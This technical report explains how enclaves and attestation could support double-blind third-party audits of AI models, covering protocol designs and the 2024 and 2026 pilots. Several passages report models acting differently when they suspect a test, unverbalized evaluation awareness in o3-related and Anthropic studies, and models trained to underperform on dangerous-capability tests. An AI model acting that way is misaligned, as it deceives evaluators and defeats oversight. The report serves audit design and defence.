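# Confidential computing for third-party AI audits: performance costs and information leakage

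## Why auditors and developers both have secrets, and what an enclave promises

A third-party AI audit is a test of an AI model by an organisation that did not build it. The developer owns the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training that turn a question into an answer. The auditor brings test questions, usually called prompts, and a method for scoring the answers. Confidential computing is a family of hardware techniques for processing data on a machine whose operator cannot read that data. In an audit, it would let the model answer the auditor's prompts without the auditor seeing the weights or the developer seeing the prompts. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) call this a double-blind evaluation in *Double Blind Evals*.

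### Who has to give something up

An outside auditor normally reaches a commercial model through the developer's API, the interface that customers' programs use to send text to the model and get answers back. The auditor's prompts arrive on the developer's servers in plain text. To keep them private, the auditor would need the model's weights so that it could run the model on its own machines. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but with a proprietary model, either the auditor risks exposing its prompts or the developer risks exposing its weights. One side took such a risk in every test of a proprietary model before a 2026 pilot with Google's Gemini, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, an announcement from OpenMined, the nonprofit whose software ran the pilot.

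Auditors fear contamination, in which test questions enter the model's training data and a high score then reflects memory. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, compare this to a student who has peeked at the exam. Contamination is common. In *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI reports that every frontier model it examined could reproduce, for certain tasks in this popular set of programming problems, either the original human-written fix or details of the problem text word for word. OpenAI also found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems that were in their training data.

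*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) measures leakage in base models, which have completed only the first and largest stage of training. It counts a test example as leaked only if the model writes out the complete question, any options or context, and the reference answer. On HumanEval, a public set of 164 short programming problems, 9.1% of the examples leaked from DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base and 6.7% from Hy3-preview-Base. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base was given one HumanEval problem, answered it, and then continued through the test set in order. These percentages are probably lower bounds, because training on a question can improve a model's answer even if the model cannot recite the question. Trask and colleagues also cite Xu and colleagues (2024), who found strong evidence of leakage in roughly half of 31 models, and Schaeffer and colleagues (2026), who found that contamination inflates scores more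 in larger models.

All of this evidence comes from published benchmarks, whose questions circulate on the open web. It shows how much contamination harms a test, but not that any developer has trained on prompts an auditor sent through an API.

Developers guard a model's weights because anyone with a copy has the product, and nobody can take the copy back. Frontier weights, those of the most capable models, also represent an enormous investment and may have dangerous uses. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received an unencrypted copy of frontier weights in order to keep a benchmark secret. Some evaluators get direct access to study a model's internals, but they tend to have close ties to the developer, and some are its employees.

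An honest auditor can still leak a model's weights. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) lists ways a remote audit can go wrong, from an evaluator leaving login details in an unsecured folder to a state espionage programme using previously unseen attacks. An audit firm with a dozen staff would be an easier target than the developer.

Until recently, auditors and developers relied on agreements to protect their secrets. Developers signed confidentiality terms and ran "zero-logging" systems, which are supposed to keep no record of the prompts. Isaac and colleagues write that these measures have long kept outside prompts confidential. That may well be true, but the auditor has no way to check it. A prompt could accidentally be saved in a debugging file and end up in next year's training data. The auditor would then see a better score, which real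 progress could also produce, so a penalty clause for the breach would rarely be applied. Contracts that bind the auditor are also limited, because damages do not bring back stolen weights. Tlaie and Farrell therefore treat non-disclosure clauses and staff training as a supplement to technical protection.

### How much of the model the auditor needs

This conflict grows as the auditor asks harder questions, because answering them requires more access to the model. Tlaie and Farrell sort audits by the access they require. With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs and sees outputs, which is enough for red-teaming, where testers try to provoke the model into breaking its rules. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next word, or its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. White-box access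 is full access to the model's internals, including its weights.

They also describe "de facto white-box" access, a level just short of white-box access in which the auditor can indirectly run any procedure on the model but can't copy its parameters. This level matters most for confidential computing because an audit inside sealed hardware could in principle give the auditor the results of white-box methods while keeping the weights out of reach.

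Outputs alone cannot show whether a model can tell a test from real use. A model could pass every black-box audit by behaving well only when it suspects a test. In *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting deception by AI models, describes an experiment in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. When they removed passages in which o3 speculated that it was in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Ordinary API customers cannot edit a model's reasoning like this.

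Reading the model's reasoning is not enough either. Apollo Research reports that Anthropic looked for the same awareness in the activations of its Mythos Preview model and found unverbalized awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for verbalized awareness. Inferences from activations can be wrong, but given the size of the gap, an auditor who sees only text would probably miss most cases. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have access to activations by default wherever they can reasonably suspect this behaviour, and expects that isolated environments could make such access safe for the developer.

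### Inside an enclave

In theory, the parties could keep their secrets encrypted throughout by using homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, rules this out for now as too slow and immature for AI models. The weights and the prompts therefore have to be unencrypted in the same place while the model runs. That place can be an enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), which is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine, including its administrator.

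The isolation starts in the factory, where the manufacturer burns different secret numbers into each processor. The chip uses these numbers to derive a private key, with which it can sign messages, and a matching public key, with which anyone can check the signatures. The manufacturer also publishes certificates for the public keys, so an outsider can tell a real chip's signature from a forgery.

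A second key protects the memory. The chip creates a new one each time an enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops. According to the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, the processor decrypts data after fetching it from memory and encrypts the result before writing it back. No software on the machine can read the key, whatever its privileges. Software inside the enclave encrypts data before writing it to disk, using keys that exist only in the protected memory.

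Newer enclave designs protect an entire virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system that shares a physical server with others. Normally the hypervisor, the program that manages the sharing, can read the memory of every virtual machine it runs, and so can the cloud company's administrators. With an enclave, they can still start and stop the virtual machine but can't read its memory. An older design, Intel's SGX, protects a single process instead. That leaves less software to trust, but programmers have to split their applications in two to use it, and ANSSI notes that it lacks GPU support.

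A large AI model runs mainly on GPUs, which are separate from the processor, so data sent to an ordinary GPU would leave the enclave in readable form. A GPU in confidential mode joins the enclave. It blocks the host from its memory, turns off the debugging and performance-counting features that could expose a computation, and can produce a signed report about its state. The processor and the GPU then set up an encrypted link. Software in the processor's enclave decrypts the weights and prompts and encrypts them again for the GPU, which decrypts them on arrival. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a workaround, which they call "not airtight", for GPUs without a confidential mode. The system reserves the GPU for the enclave but leaves the traffic unencrypted.

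Four product names come up constantly:

- Intel TDX turns a virtual machine on an Intel server processor into an enclave.
- AMD SEV-SNP does the same on AMD server processors; AMD introduced the virtual-machine approach.
- AWS Nitro Enclaves are isolated virtual machines in Amazon's cloud, which can communicate only through a local channel to their host.
- NVIDIA's H100 and some later GPUs offer confidential mode, and work together with an enclave on the processor.

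An enclave shrinks the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware, firmware and software that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. On an ordinary cloud server, this includes the hypervisor and the host's operating system, which the cloud company controls. An enclave removes both from the trusted computing base, but the chip, its firmware and every program inside the enclave must still be trusted.

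### Attestation, or how to know what is running

So far the enclave keeps the host out, but nobody outside knows what is in it. The program inside might copy every prompt to the developer. Before either side hands over a secret, it needs evidence about the software, and the hardware supplies this through attestation, a signed report that states which software the enclave is running. It works like this:

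1. As the enclave starts up, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before handing control to it. A hash is a short number calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the number. These hashes are called measurements. They run from the first firmware through the operating system to the application.
2. The enclave generates a new pair of keys and puts the public one in its report.
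3. The verifier (the auditor, say) sends a random number that it has never used before. The chip signs a report containing the measurements, the enclave's public key and this number.
4. The verifier checks that the signature leads back to the manufacturer's certificate and that the random number is its own. It compares every measurement with the value it expects, and rejects the report if the chip's firmware is too old.
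5. Only if everything matches does the verifier release the key to its data, encrypted so that this enclave alone can open it.

The random number prevents replays. Without it, a dishonest host could record a valid report from a real enclave and present it later from an unprotected machine. The public key in the report protects the data if an attacker's machine forwards another machine's valid report and receives the data itself. The verifier encrypts the data to that key, so only the machine described in the report can read it.

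In an audit, the developer and the auditor each go through these steps separately. The developer can leave its encrypted weights in ordinary cloud storage, because it only needs to keep the much smaller decryption key secret. The auditor withholds the key to its prompts in the same way. Neither can hide secrets in the enclave's starting program, because the host loads that program in readable form, so both have to send their secrets in afterwards.

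Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn about two mundane mistakes that can defeat this protection. The first can occur when the developer keeps its key in the cloud company's key-management service, under a rule that only the right enclave may use it. Anyone with permission to edit that rule can grant themselves the key without going through the enclave. The second occurs when engineers fix a flaw in the enclave's software but leave the old version's hash on the list of accepted values. An attacker can then start the old version, pass attestation and exploit the flaw.

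### From a hash to the code

Step 4 assumes that the verifier knows which values to expect, which is difficult because a hash cannot be turned back into the program that produced it. If the developer compiles the enclave software and announces the resulting hash, the auditor can confirm only that the enclave is running whatever the developer compiled. That might be the source code the auditor has read, or the same code with three extra lines that save the prompts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that if one party alone controls the build, the other parties lose their assurance, even if no one has tampered with anything.

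A reproducible build lets the auditor link the hash in the attestation report to source code it can read. Programmers set up the build so that the same source code always produces a bit-for-bit identical file. Ordinary builds often don't, for trivial reasons such as a timestamp in the output. The auditor reads the source code, builds it on its own computer, and compares the hash of the result with the one in the report. If the hashes match, the enclave is running the code that the auditor read. The auditor can also leave the rebuilding to someone it trusts. Trask and colleagues point out that one honest rebuilder who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution.

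If a build is not reproducible, engineers can use analysis tools to compare the finished program with its source, but this takes more work and is less conclusive. Even with a reproducible build, somebody still has to read the source, because any security hole in it will also be in the finished program.

The method does not cover the lowest layers, because processor makers keep their microcode and security firmware closed and nobody else can rebuild them. Trask and colleagues think this is tolerable because the whole scheme already depends on the manufacturer's signature, and because every customer gets the same firmware, so a cloud operator cannot use it to target one customer.

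The layers just above are a bigger practical worry. In October 2025, ANSSI found that no cloud company's confidential virtual machines let customers verify the complete start-up chain. Cloud companies often supply the first firmware themselves and do not open it for review. Many also record the later measurements in a simulated security chip whose code customers cannot inspect. Any of these gaps could let a rogue administrator insert altered code. The Gemini pilot had a similar problem because parts of Google's software were not independently reproducible.

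### What the hardware does not promise

The enclave's guarantees depend on the hardware manufacturer being honest and competent. If its signing keys or the secrets in a chip leak, an attacker can forge attestation reports, and the guarantees no longer hold. According to Trask and colleagues, the cloud company and the hardware manufacturer would have to collude to break the guarantees, and a user who thinks that unlikely can have "very high confidence" in the result.

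ANSSI points out that manufacturers explicitly exclude physical attacks from what their products defend against, and a cloud company has physical access to its own servers. Researchers have extracted keys by attacking the hardware without the manufacturer's help. Manufacturers also exclude several kinds of side channel, which are unintended signals, such as patterns of memory access, that an observer can use to work out secrets. ANSSI considers confidential computing a useful extra layer of defence, but it advises users who consider their cloud provider hostile not to rely on it and to move to a provider they trust or to hardware under their own physical control.

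The security of an audit therefore depends heavily on who hosts the enclave. If a neutral company hosts it, an attack requires that company to side with the developer against the auditor, or the reverse. If the developer is itself a cloud company and hosts the test, it has both a motive to look at the prompts and physical access to the machine. The lack of protection against physical attack also matters for the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise, strongly recommends confidential computing for models that need protection from the most capable state attackers, but only if the enclave resists physical attack. According to ANSSI, the manufacturers do not offer that resistance.

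An enclave also does not make the software inside it trustworthy. Attestation identifies a program but does not assess its quality. Secrets can leak through a bug or a forgotten remote-login service even when every measurement matches. Operating systems for such enclaves therefore disable remote login and restrict outgoing messages. Audits make securing the software harder because the auditor and the developer may each want to bring code that the other is not allowed to read. The answers and scores that the program is supposed to release also carry information, which memory encryption does not protect.

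Finally, whoever controls the host can switch the enclave off. In Trask and colleagues' design, this is the only privilege that the party launching the enclave has over the other party. If the machine shuts down halfway through a test, the auditor's prompts stay secret, but the auditor gets no result and cannot tell from the hardware whether the shutdown was deliberate or caused by a fault.

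## How an audit runs inside an enclave: protocol designs and their assumptions

An enclave protects one customer's data from the company that runs the machine. In an audit, two customers share the same enclave, and each also wants protection from the other. That protection has to come from the program they run there and how they agree on it, because the hardware alone does not provide it.

### Two secrets and one agreed program

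Trask and colleagues start from the millionaires' problem, a classic cryptography puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without telling each other how much they have. One launches an enclave with a short open-source program that accepts a balance from each, outputs who has more, deletes everything and shuts down. Both read the program, check the attestation report against the program's hash, and then upload their balances.

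If the hardware works and the program does what both millionaires think it does, each learns who is richer and whatever can be inferred from that. For example, a millionaire with five million who learns that the other is richer knows that the other has more than five million. The enclave also cannot check that either of them entered a true figure. Audits have the same two limits. A result usually reveals a little about the secrets used to produce it, and the developer could upload a model that differs from the one its customers use.

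*Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) compares joint control over information to a safety-deposit box with several keys. In an enclave, each party's key is its approval of the program, which is meaningful only if that party has read the program.

In an AI audit, the developer and the auditor may be unwilling to let each other read all their code, because it may contain trade secrets. The developer supplies inference code, which turns weights and a prompt into an answer and can reveal the model's architecture. The auditor often supplies code that scores and analyses the answers. If the auditor approves the inference code without reading it, they cannot rule out that it copies the prompts to the developer, but reading it would expose a secret that the enclave was supposed to protect.

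Some audits avoid this problem. If the model's architecture is public, the inference code can be public too, and only the weights need hiding. An auditor whose only secret is a list of prompts can likewise publish the scoring code.

### The PySyft procedure

PySyft, OpenMined's open-source software, manages the exchange of code and approvals. In the version that Trask and colleagues describe, an audit goes like this:

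1. One party launches the enclave, and both check its attestation report.
2. Each party can share a mock version of its secret, which is a fake model or dataset with the same interface as the real one and invented contents. The other party writes and tests its code against the mock. If the model uses a standard interface, the developer can simply name it.
3. Both parties upload their code and their real assets to the enclave.
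4. Each party downloads the other's code, reviews it, and sends the enclave its approval.
5. Once the enclave has both approvals, it runs the code.
6. The enclave releases the result to the recipients the parties chose when they submitted the code, which can be one party or both.
7. The enclave shuts down.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes an earlier version, piloted in 2024, in which each organisation kept its assets on its own server until both had approved the code. In the newer version, the enclave holds both organisations' assets before either has approved the code, so they also rely on PySyft to block unapproved code during that time. The extra risk is probably small, since both can inspect PySyft.

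The code comes with policies attached. According to OpenMined's *Syft Code Policies*, an input policy can restrict a program to one named dataset, and an output policy can allow the program to run only once. PySyft offers only a few such policies and is designed for a person to review the code as well.

Older versions of PySyft relied on the reviewer to catch dangerous code. GitLab's security advisory *CVE-2026-31220* (2026) reports that versions up to 0.9.5 did not check submitted code for operations such as opening files or running system commands, and ran approved code inside the server's own process without isolating it. GitLab lists the severity as 9.8, or critical. A reviewer who missed one malicious line could therefore give its author control of the server, and attestation would not reveal the problem. The 2024 procedure also allowed evaluation code to import outside Python packages,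 which a careful reviewer would have had to read too. The 2026 Gemini pilot used version 0.10.x, which the advisory does not list as affected.

The object an enclave loads into memory may differ from the file a reviewer approved. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) addresses this problem for LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that customise a model. The adapter's owner and the client who sends it queries each attest the same enclave directly, and the design ties their approvals to objects the enclave has verified in memory. An audit could use the same check for weights, prompts and scoring code.

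### Hiding code behind an allow-list

Trask and colleagues let each party black out parts of the code so that it can be approved while staying secret. Any program is built from functions, which are built from smaller functions. The most basic operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, are too elementary to be anyone's trade secret, so the secret is in how the developer combines them.

The reviewer sees the code with the secret parts redacted, along with a guarantee that those parts call only functions from an agreed list. No function on the list may send data out of the enclave or write it to a place from which it would leave. When a party submits its code, the tool syft-restrict checks the code against the list. The approach suits models written with open-source libraries such as PyTorch and JAX, where anyone can see which functions do arithmetic and which use the network.

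A checker that allows only functions on an approved list stops hidden code from opening a connection and sending out the prompts, provided the list is correct and the code cannot bypass the checker. If no function on the list can send data, no combination of them can. One wrongly listed function would be enough to break the guarantee.

The restriction does not cover what the hidden code returns. If an auditor's redacted scoring function has access to the model's activations, it could encode some of them in the later decimals of a score using only arithmetic, and the enclave would deliver that score to the auditor as the approved result. Trask and colleagues say that the auditor's list should contain only "non-ip-leaking" functions, meaning ones that do not leak the developer's intellectual property. But whether a function leaks depends on how the code uses it, since even addition can be used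 to encode a message. The parties therefore also need an egress control, a rule enforced inside the enclave on what may leave it, in what form and how much.

Hidden code can also send signals through its running time. It could repeat a pointless multiplication whenever a prompt mentions a certain topic, and whoever operates the machine could measure the delay. This is most worrying when the developer also operates the machine.

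Finally, an allow-list does not guarantee that the auditor tests the model as customers use it. Redacted inference code could add an instruction to every prompt telling the model to be especially careful. The prompts would stay secret and the code would pass syft-restrict's checks, but the auditor would get safer answers than ordinary customers do.

DEFLECTION, an older design, enforces stricter rules on hidden code. Liu, Wang and colleagues describe it in *Practical and Efficient in-Enclave Verification of Privacy Compliance*, and built it for cases such as a drug company running a secret algorithm on a hospital's records. The algorithm's owner compiles the code with a special compiler, which inserts a safety check before each critical operation, such as a write to memory. A small public program inside the enclave then disassembles the compiled code and rejects it if any check is missing.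 Both sides attest this public program, so the hospital does not need to see the algorithm.

DEFLECTION blocks writes to memory outside the enclave, encrypts network traffic and limits some covert signals. Enforcing all of its rules slowed programs by about 20% on average, or about 10% without the protection against side channels and covert signals. The parties must trust the hardware and the verifier, which is part of an in-enclave program of about 2,000 lines, but they don't have to trust the compiler, because the verifier checks the compiler's output. The prototype runs on Intel SGX without a GPU, so it could not be used to audit a frontier model as it stands, but it is a model for how to check secret code.

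The Gemini pilot only partly implemented the allow-list. Rewriting Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to use only open-source functions would have taken too much engineering, so some of Google's code was neither open to inspection nor restricted to the list. AVERI, the research institute that ran one of the evaluations, knew and accepted this. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. The auditor therefore had to trust Google on two points where the full design would not have required it.

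### Sandboxing the code

Another approach lets hidden code compute whatever its owner wants but restricts what that code can access. In *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)*, Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues (2026) put each party's code in its own sandbox inside the enclave. They use WebAssembly, a program format originally designed for browsers, in which a component can use only resources it has been explicitly granted. Components do not share memory and can communicate only through declared functions.

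The parties agree on a Commitment Manifest, which lists the participants, their components, the channels permitted between components, and the outputs each participant may receive. The enclave includes the manifest in its attestation report and does not allow changes to the manifest while it runs. For an audit, the manifest might let the auditor's component send prompts to the model's component and receive answers, and give the developer's side no other output. Both parties then review the manifest and the sandbox software, but neither reads the other's code.

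The manifest has to be part of the attested state, or a host could swap in a more permissive one. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) likewise concludes that developers should measure critical data and never trust data they have not measured.

Thijsman and colleagues argue that existing products are weaker on this point. In Microsoft's Azure Confidential Clean Rooms, components appear to have access to one another's data, and participants can change the rules by vote. The manifest in Cocos AI, a platform for confidential machine learning, lists the datasets and algorithms but does not control how data moves between them. On a prototype using AMD SEV-SNP, the slowdown from 2cVM ranged from almost none for programs that read memory in order to roughly a doubling of running time for programs that jump around in it.

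The sandbox is a stronger barrier than an allow-list because it does not depend on classifying hundreds of library functions correctly. But a component can still hide secrets in a permitted output, so 2cVM needs limits on outputs as much as PySyft does.

### Attestable Audits: from a test to the model that users get

So far the result matters only to the two parties who agreed on the test, but a regulator or customer wants to know whether the model now answering questions is the one that passed. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-stage protocol for this. Each stage produces an attestation that anyone can check later.

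They write an attestation as

$$A = (\{d, \ldots\}, \mathrm{PCR}, \sigma)$$

where $d$ is any data that the program in the enclave asks the hardware to include, PCR (for "platform configuration registers") is the set of measurements of the loaded software, and $\sigma$ is a signature over both, made with the hardware vendor's key. $A_{in \to out}$ means an attestation that binds the hash of an input to the hash of an output.

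The optional **Prepare** stage produces a quantised model $M_q$, which stores each weight with fewer bits, for enclaves too small to hold the full model $M$. The developer checks the attestation of a fresh enclave and sends the enclave an encrypted copy of $M$. The enclave decrypts and quantises $M$, hashes both versions, and publishes the attestation $A_{M \to M_q}$ to a transparency log, a public record of attestations. It then encrypts $M_q$ and returns it to the developer.

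**Audit.** The auditor and a regulator first agree on the audit code $AC$ and the audit dataset $AD$. The developer and the auditor each check a new enclave and upload their encrypted material. The enclave runs $AC$ on the model in a sandbox, using the questions in $AD$, and outputs a single combined result $R$. It publishes $R$ together with

$$A_{M_q,\,AC+AD \to R}$$

which is supposed to show that the model with this hash got this result on the audit with this hash. The questions stay secret, but the auditor cannot change them afterwards without changing the hash.

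**Serve.** A third enclave downloads the earlier attestations and includes them in its own. The developer loads $M$. The enclave hashes it, compares the hash with the recorded one, and shuts down if they differ. A user then sends an encrypted prompt $p$ and receives the answer $x$ along with $A_{M,\,p \to x,\,R}$, which links the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the audit result.

To check that the served model is the audited one, the user (in practice, her software) does the following:

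1. She verifies the vendor's signature on the serving enclave's attestation and compares its measurements with those of the published software. This tells her that the enclave really does check the model's hash before answering.
2. She finds the audit attestation in the log and verifies it in the same way.
3. She compares the hashes. If the auditor tested $M$ itself, the hash in her reply must match the one in the audit record. If the auditor tested $M_q$, her hash must match the full model in the preparation record, and the quantised model in that record must match the one in the audit record.
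4. She checks that the audit's hash belongs to a test that the regulator approved, and that $p$ and $x$ are the prompt she sent and the answer she got.

A match in step 3 means the weights are identical. Any change to the weights, even a small update that fixes a flaw, prevents a match, so the developer needs a new audit. The user can keep the attestation and show it to a regulator as proof that an audited model gave a bad answer.

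In the audit stage of the published pseudocode, the data passed to the signing function include the hashes of the model and the audit but not $R$. An implementation that followed the pseudocode literally would produce a valid signature that does not cover the score, so somebody could publish a false $R$ next to it. It is clear from the paper's text that the signature is meant to cover the result, and adding the hash of $R$ to the signed data would fix the omission.

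Quantisation creates a more serious weakness. The chain proves that $M_q$ came from $M$, but users of $M$ have to assume that the two behave alike. In Schnabl and colleagues' tests with Llama 3.1, the quantised model in the enclave scored 51.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, against 58.9% for the unquantised model on a GPU, although the two runs also differed in how much text the model could take in. Rates of toxic output were close, at 2.4% and 2.6%. Similar averages give some reassurance if the developer is honest, but a dishonest developer might train a model to behave well only after quantisation. The easiest remedy is to audit the exact model that users get, which requires an enclave with a GPU. The prototype ran only on CPUs, at 21.7 times the cost of ordinary GPU inference.

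The hash also has to cover everything that affects the model's answers. Commercial models usually run with standing instructions, filters and search tools, and a developer can use these to change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. A complete check would need to measure these components both during the audit and when the model is serving users.

Schnabl and colleagues assume an attacker who may control the network, take snapshots of memory, roll back a virtual machine or exploit side channels. They rely on isolation and memory encryption to stop the attacks on the machine itself, which is more protection than the manufacturers promise. Running the audit on several brands of hardware would let each user choose which manufacturer's attestation to trust, but breaking any one brand's enclave would be enough to leak both the weights and the questions.

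MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* points out that most attestation checks software only when it starts, and an attacker can still compromise it later. Attestable Audits reduces this risk by giving every user session a fresh enclave with empty memory.

Users of real services cannot yet rely on this kind of check. *Is private inference real yet?*, a review of companies that offer attested AI models, found that one service's measured start-up script gave the operator a remote login as of May 2026. A matching hash therefore did not keep the operator out. Another service disclosed too little about its software for users to verify it.

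### Cove: reusable steps

Attestable Audits sets a fixed order of stages and a fixed role for each party, so an audit with two developers, or with a separate company to score the answers, would need a new protocol and a new analysis of who trusts whom. *Cove*, a framework presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, instead treats each attested computation as a building block that auditors can reuse and combine into workflows with several stages and parties.

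The framework can express three kinds of audit, in increasing order of complexity: capability-attested inference, attested confidential benchmarks and bilateral capability verification. Its open-source implementation runs on Intel TDX through dstack, a software platform from the cloud company Phala. The end-to-end demonstration covers a confidential benchmark, so bilateral capability verification remains a design.

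Combining steps saves design work, but longer workflows give an attacker more targets, because the audit is reliable only if every enclave in the chain is secure. In Attestable Audits, an attacker who compromised the preparation-stage enclave could get a signed record linking the developer's model to an unrelated, safer one. The audit enclave would test the safer model correctly, the hash checks in the serving enclave would all pass, and users would get a model that nobody had audited.

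### A valid attestation for a bad test

Even if every assumption holds, attestation proves only which test ran, not whether it was a good test. Three easy questions produce as valid a hash as three thousand hard ones. Users cannot read the questions, so they rely on the auditor and the regulator to choose good ones.

A developer can also test many models and report only one. Trask and colleagues cite Singh and colleagues (2025), who found that a frontier lab tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models, and published the top scorer. Each of those scores could have come with a valid attestation. A public log of every audit would expose the practice, but Schnabl and colleagues exclude attacks that block communication, so their protocol does not guarantee that a bad result reaches the log.

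A model may also deliberately underperform on tests for dangerous abilities. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose AI chips in tamper-proof cases with an open-source processor that checks how people use the chips. Users would then need to trust manufacturers much less than they do with enclaves. But the paper calls making tests robust against models trained to underperform "a very difficult open problem". The hardware might verify that no such training took place, but they expect this to be very hard without exposing private details of the training.

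Every design in the table requires the parties to trust the hardware and its manufacturer, so the second column lists only what else they must trust.

| Design | What else the parties must trust | What stays hidden, and from whom | What a successful run proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jointly read program | Their own reading of the code | Each party's data, from the other party and the host | The agreed program produced the answer |
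| PySyft in 2024, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues | The code reviewers, PySyft and the attestation services | Weights from the auditor and questions from the developer; both see the code | Both parties approved the code that ran |
| PySyft with redaction, Trask and colleagues | The above, plus the allow-list and its checker | The above, plus the redacted code | Hidden code called only listed functions |
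| DEFLECTION, Liu and colleagues | The public verifier | The program from the data's owner, and the data from the program's owner | Hidden code carries the required safety checks |
| 2cVM, Thijsman and colleagues | The sandbox and the agreed manifest | Each party's code and data from the others, except through declared channels | The enclave enforced the agreed manifest |
| Attestable Audits, Schnabl and colleagues | The enclave software, and the regulator's choice of test | Weights from the auditor and users, questions from the developer, and users' prompts from the developer | This model got this result on this audit, and the same model (or its full-size original) gave this answer |
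| *Cove* | Every enclave in the workflow and the software that connects them | Each party's weights, code or test data, from the other parties | The attested steps ran in the agreed combination |

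## Pilots between organisations, 2024 to 2026

Separate organisations have piloted PySyft's procedure in two rounds. In 2024, OpenMined ran a rehearsal with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. The rehearsal produced a useful timing, but nothing was at risk because the model and questions were already public. In 2026, Google DeepMind let two outside organisations test one of its commercial Gemini models with prompts that Google was not supposed to see. This pilot involved real secrets, but the technical report on it contains no test results.

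### The 2024 rehearsal

Each organisation contributed a stand-in for something it would normally keep secret. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small 2019 OpenAI model, in place of one of its own models. The UK institute hosted five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public dataset of biology questions and answers, in place of a confidential test. In their report on the pilot, Trask and colleagues explain that they were less interested in whether the hardware worked than in whether two organisations could agree on a computation when they might have quite different ideas about what had to stay confidential.

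The test ran in an enclave in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, on an AMD processor with SEV-SNP and an NVIDIA H100. Anthropic and the UK institute also each set up a small cluster of at least two servers for their own material. To connect everything, they had to change their firewall rules to admit each other's traffic. A security department guarding real frontier weights might take a long time to agree to that. OpenMined now lists avoiding such firewall changes among the practical problems that academic work on privacy technology has mostly overlooked.

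A researcher from either organisation could write the evaluation code and start the run once both organisations had approved it. Only that researcher received the results, but both organisations could check every action afterwards in a shared log. The code mainly ran the model on the questions, because earlier work had already covered other evaluation tasks. The researcher could see GPT-2's entire architecture. This was harmless because GPT-2 is public, but most developers of a secret model would not accept it.

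Microsoft and NVIDIA ran the services that checked the attestation reports. Trask and colleagues point out that anyone could run such a service, but that the participants have to trust whoever does. The need for this trust became a bigger issue in 2026.

### Where the 28 minutes went

Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Sending the model and questions to the enclave, running the code and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds. The participants spent the other 26 minutes and 52 seconds, or 96% of the session, deciding what to run and approving it.

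Trask and colleagues attribute the 71 seconds to immature software that more engineering could speed up. The enclave hardware can't have contributed much. Even if confidential mode added a 5% overhead to the whole process, it would account for less than four of those seconds.

Both the human time and the machine time are poor guides to how long a real audit would take. Five questions to GPT-2 is close to the smallest possible test, while thousands of prompts to a large model could take hours of GPU time. Human review would also take longer. The reviewers on the call were approving a program that handled nothing secret, so a mistake would have done no harm. If the program handled frontier weights, they would presumably read more slowly, and they might have to consult a security team and a lawyer.

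The organisers had planned to assess how far the participants trusted the system, how usable it was, and how long each organisation needed to get approval to take part. Their report gives no figure for the approvals, which probably took far longer than the call. For trust and usability, it gives the timing and some comments but no ratings.

Participants complained mainly that the process exposed them to too much technical detail. They wanted something like the padlock icon in a web browser, which indicates a secure connection without making anyone read certificates. The 2026 technical report makes the same comparison and sets such an indicator as the eventual goal for the whole industry. The padlock works because browser makers have already decided which certificate issuers to trust. Someone would have to make the equivalent decision for enclaves, and an indicator would be of little use to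 an auditor if the developer controlled what it meant.

### The Gemini pilot

Google DeepMind announced the second round, two evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, on 27 August 2026. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) ran the first with prompts from MLCommons, an industry consortium that produces shared benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the second with its own private prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

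The partners call the model "frontier-class", but Flash-Lite was the cheapest model in a family that Google had released in 2025, and Google had more capable models by the time of the announcement. However, its weights are proprietary, unlike those used in the 2024 rehearsal.

According to Trask and colleagues, the test with AVERI ran on a single virtual machine in Google Cloud, with Intel TDX on the processor and one 80 GB H100 GPU. It used Confidential Space, Google's product for running an agreed program in an enclave. The enclave received the model's uncompressed weights when it started. Google's model-serving program then ran the model and communicated with other programs on the same machine through a local socket.

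Publishing the type of machine reveals a little about the model. If all the weights were in the GPU's memory at two bytes each, a common format, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite has fewer than 40 billion parameters. An enclave can't hide that kind of information, because it comes from the description of the test.

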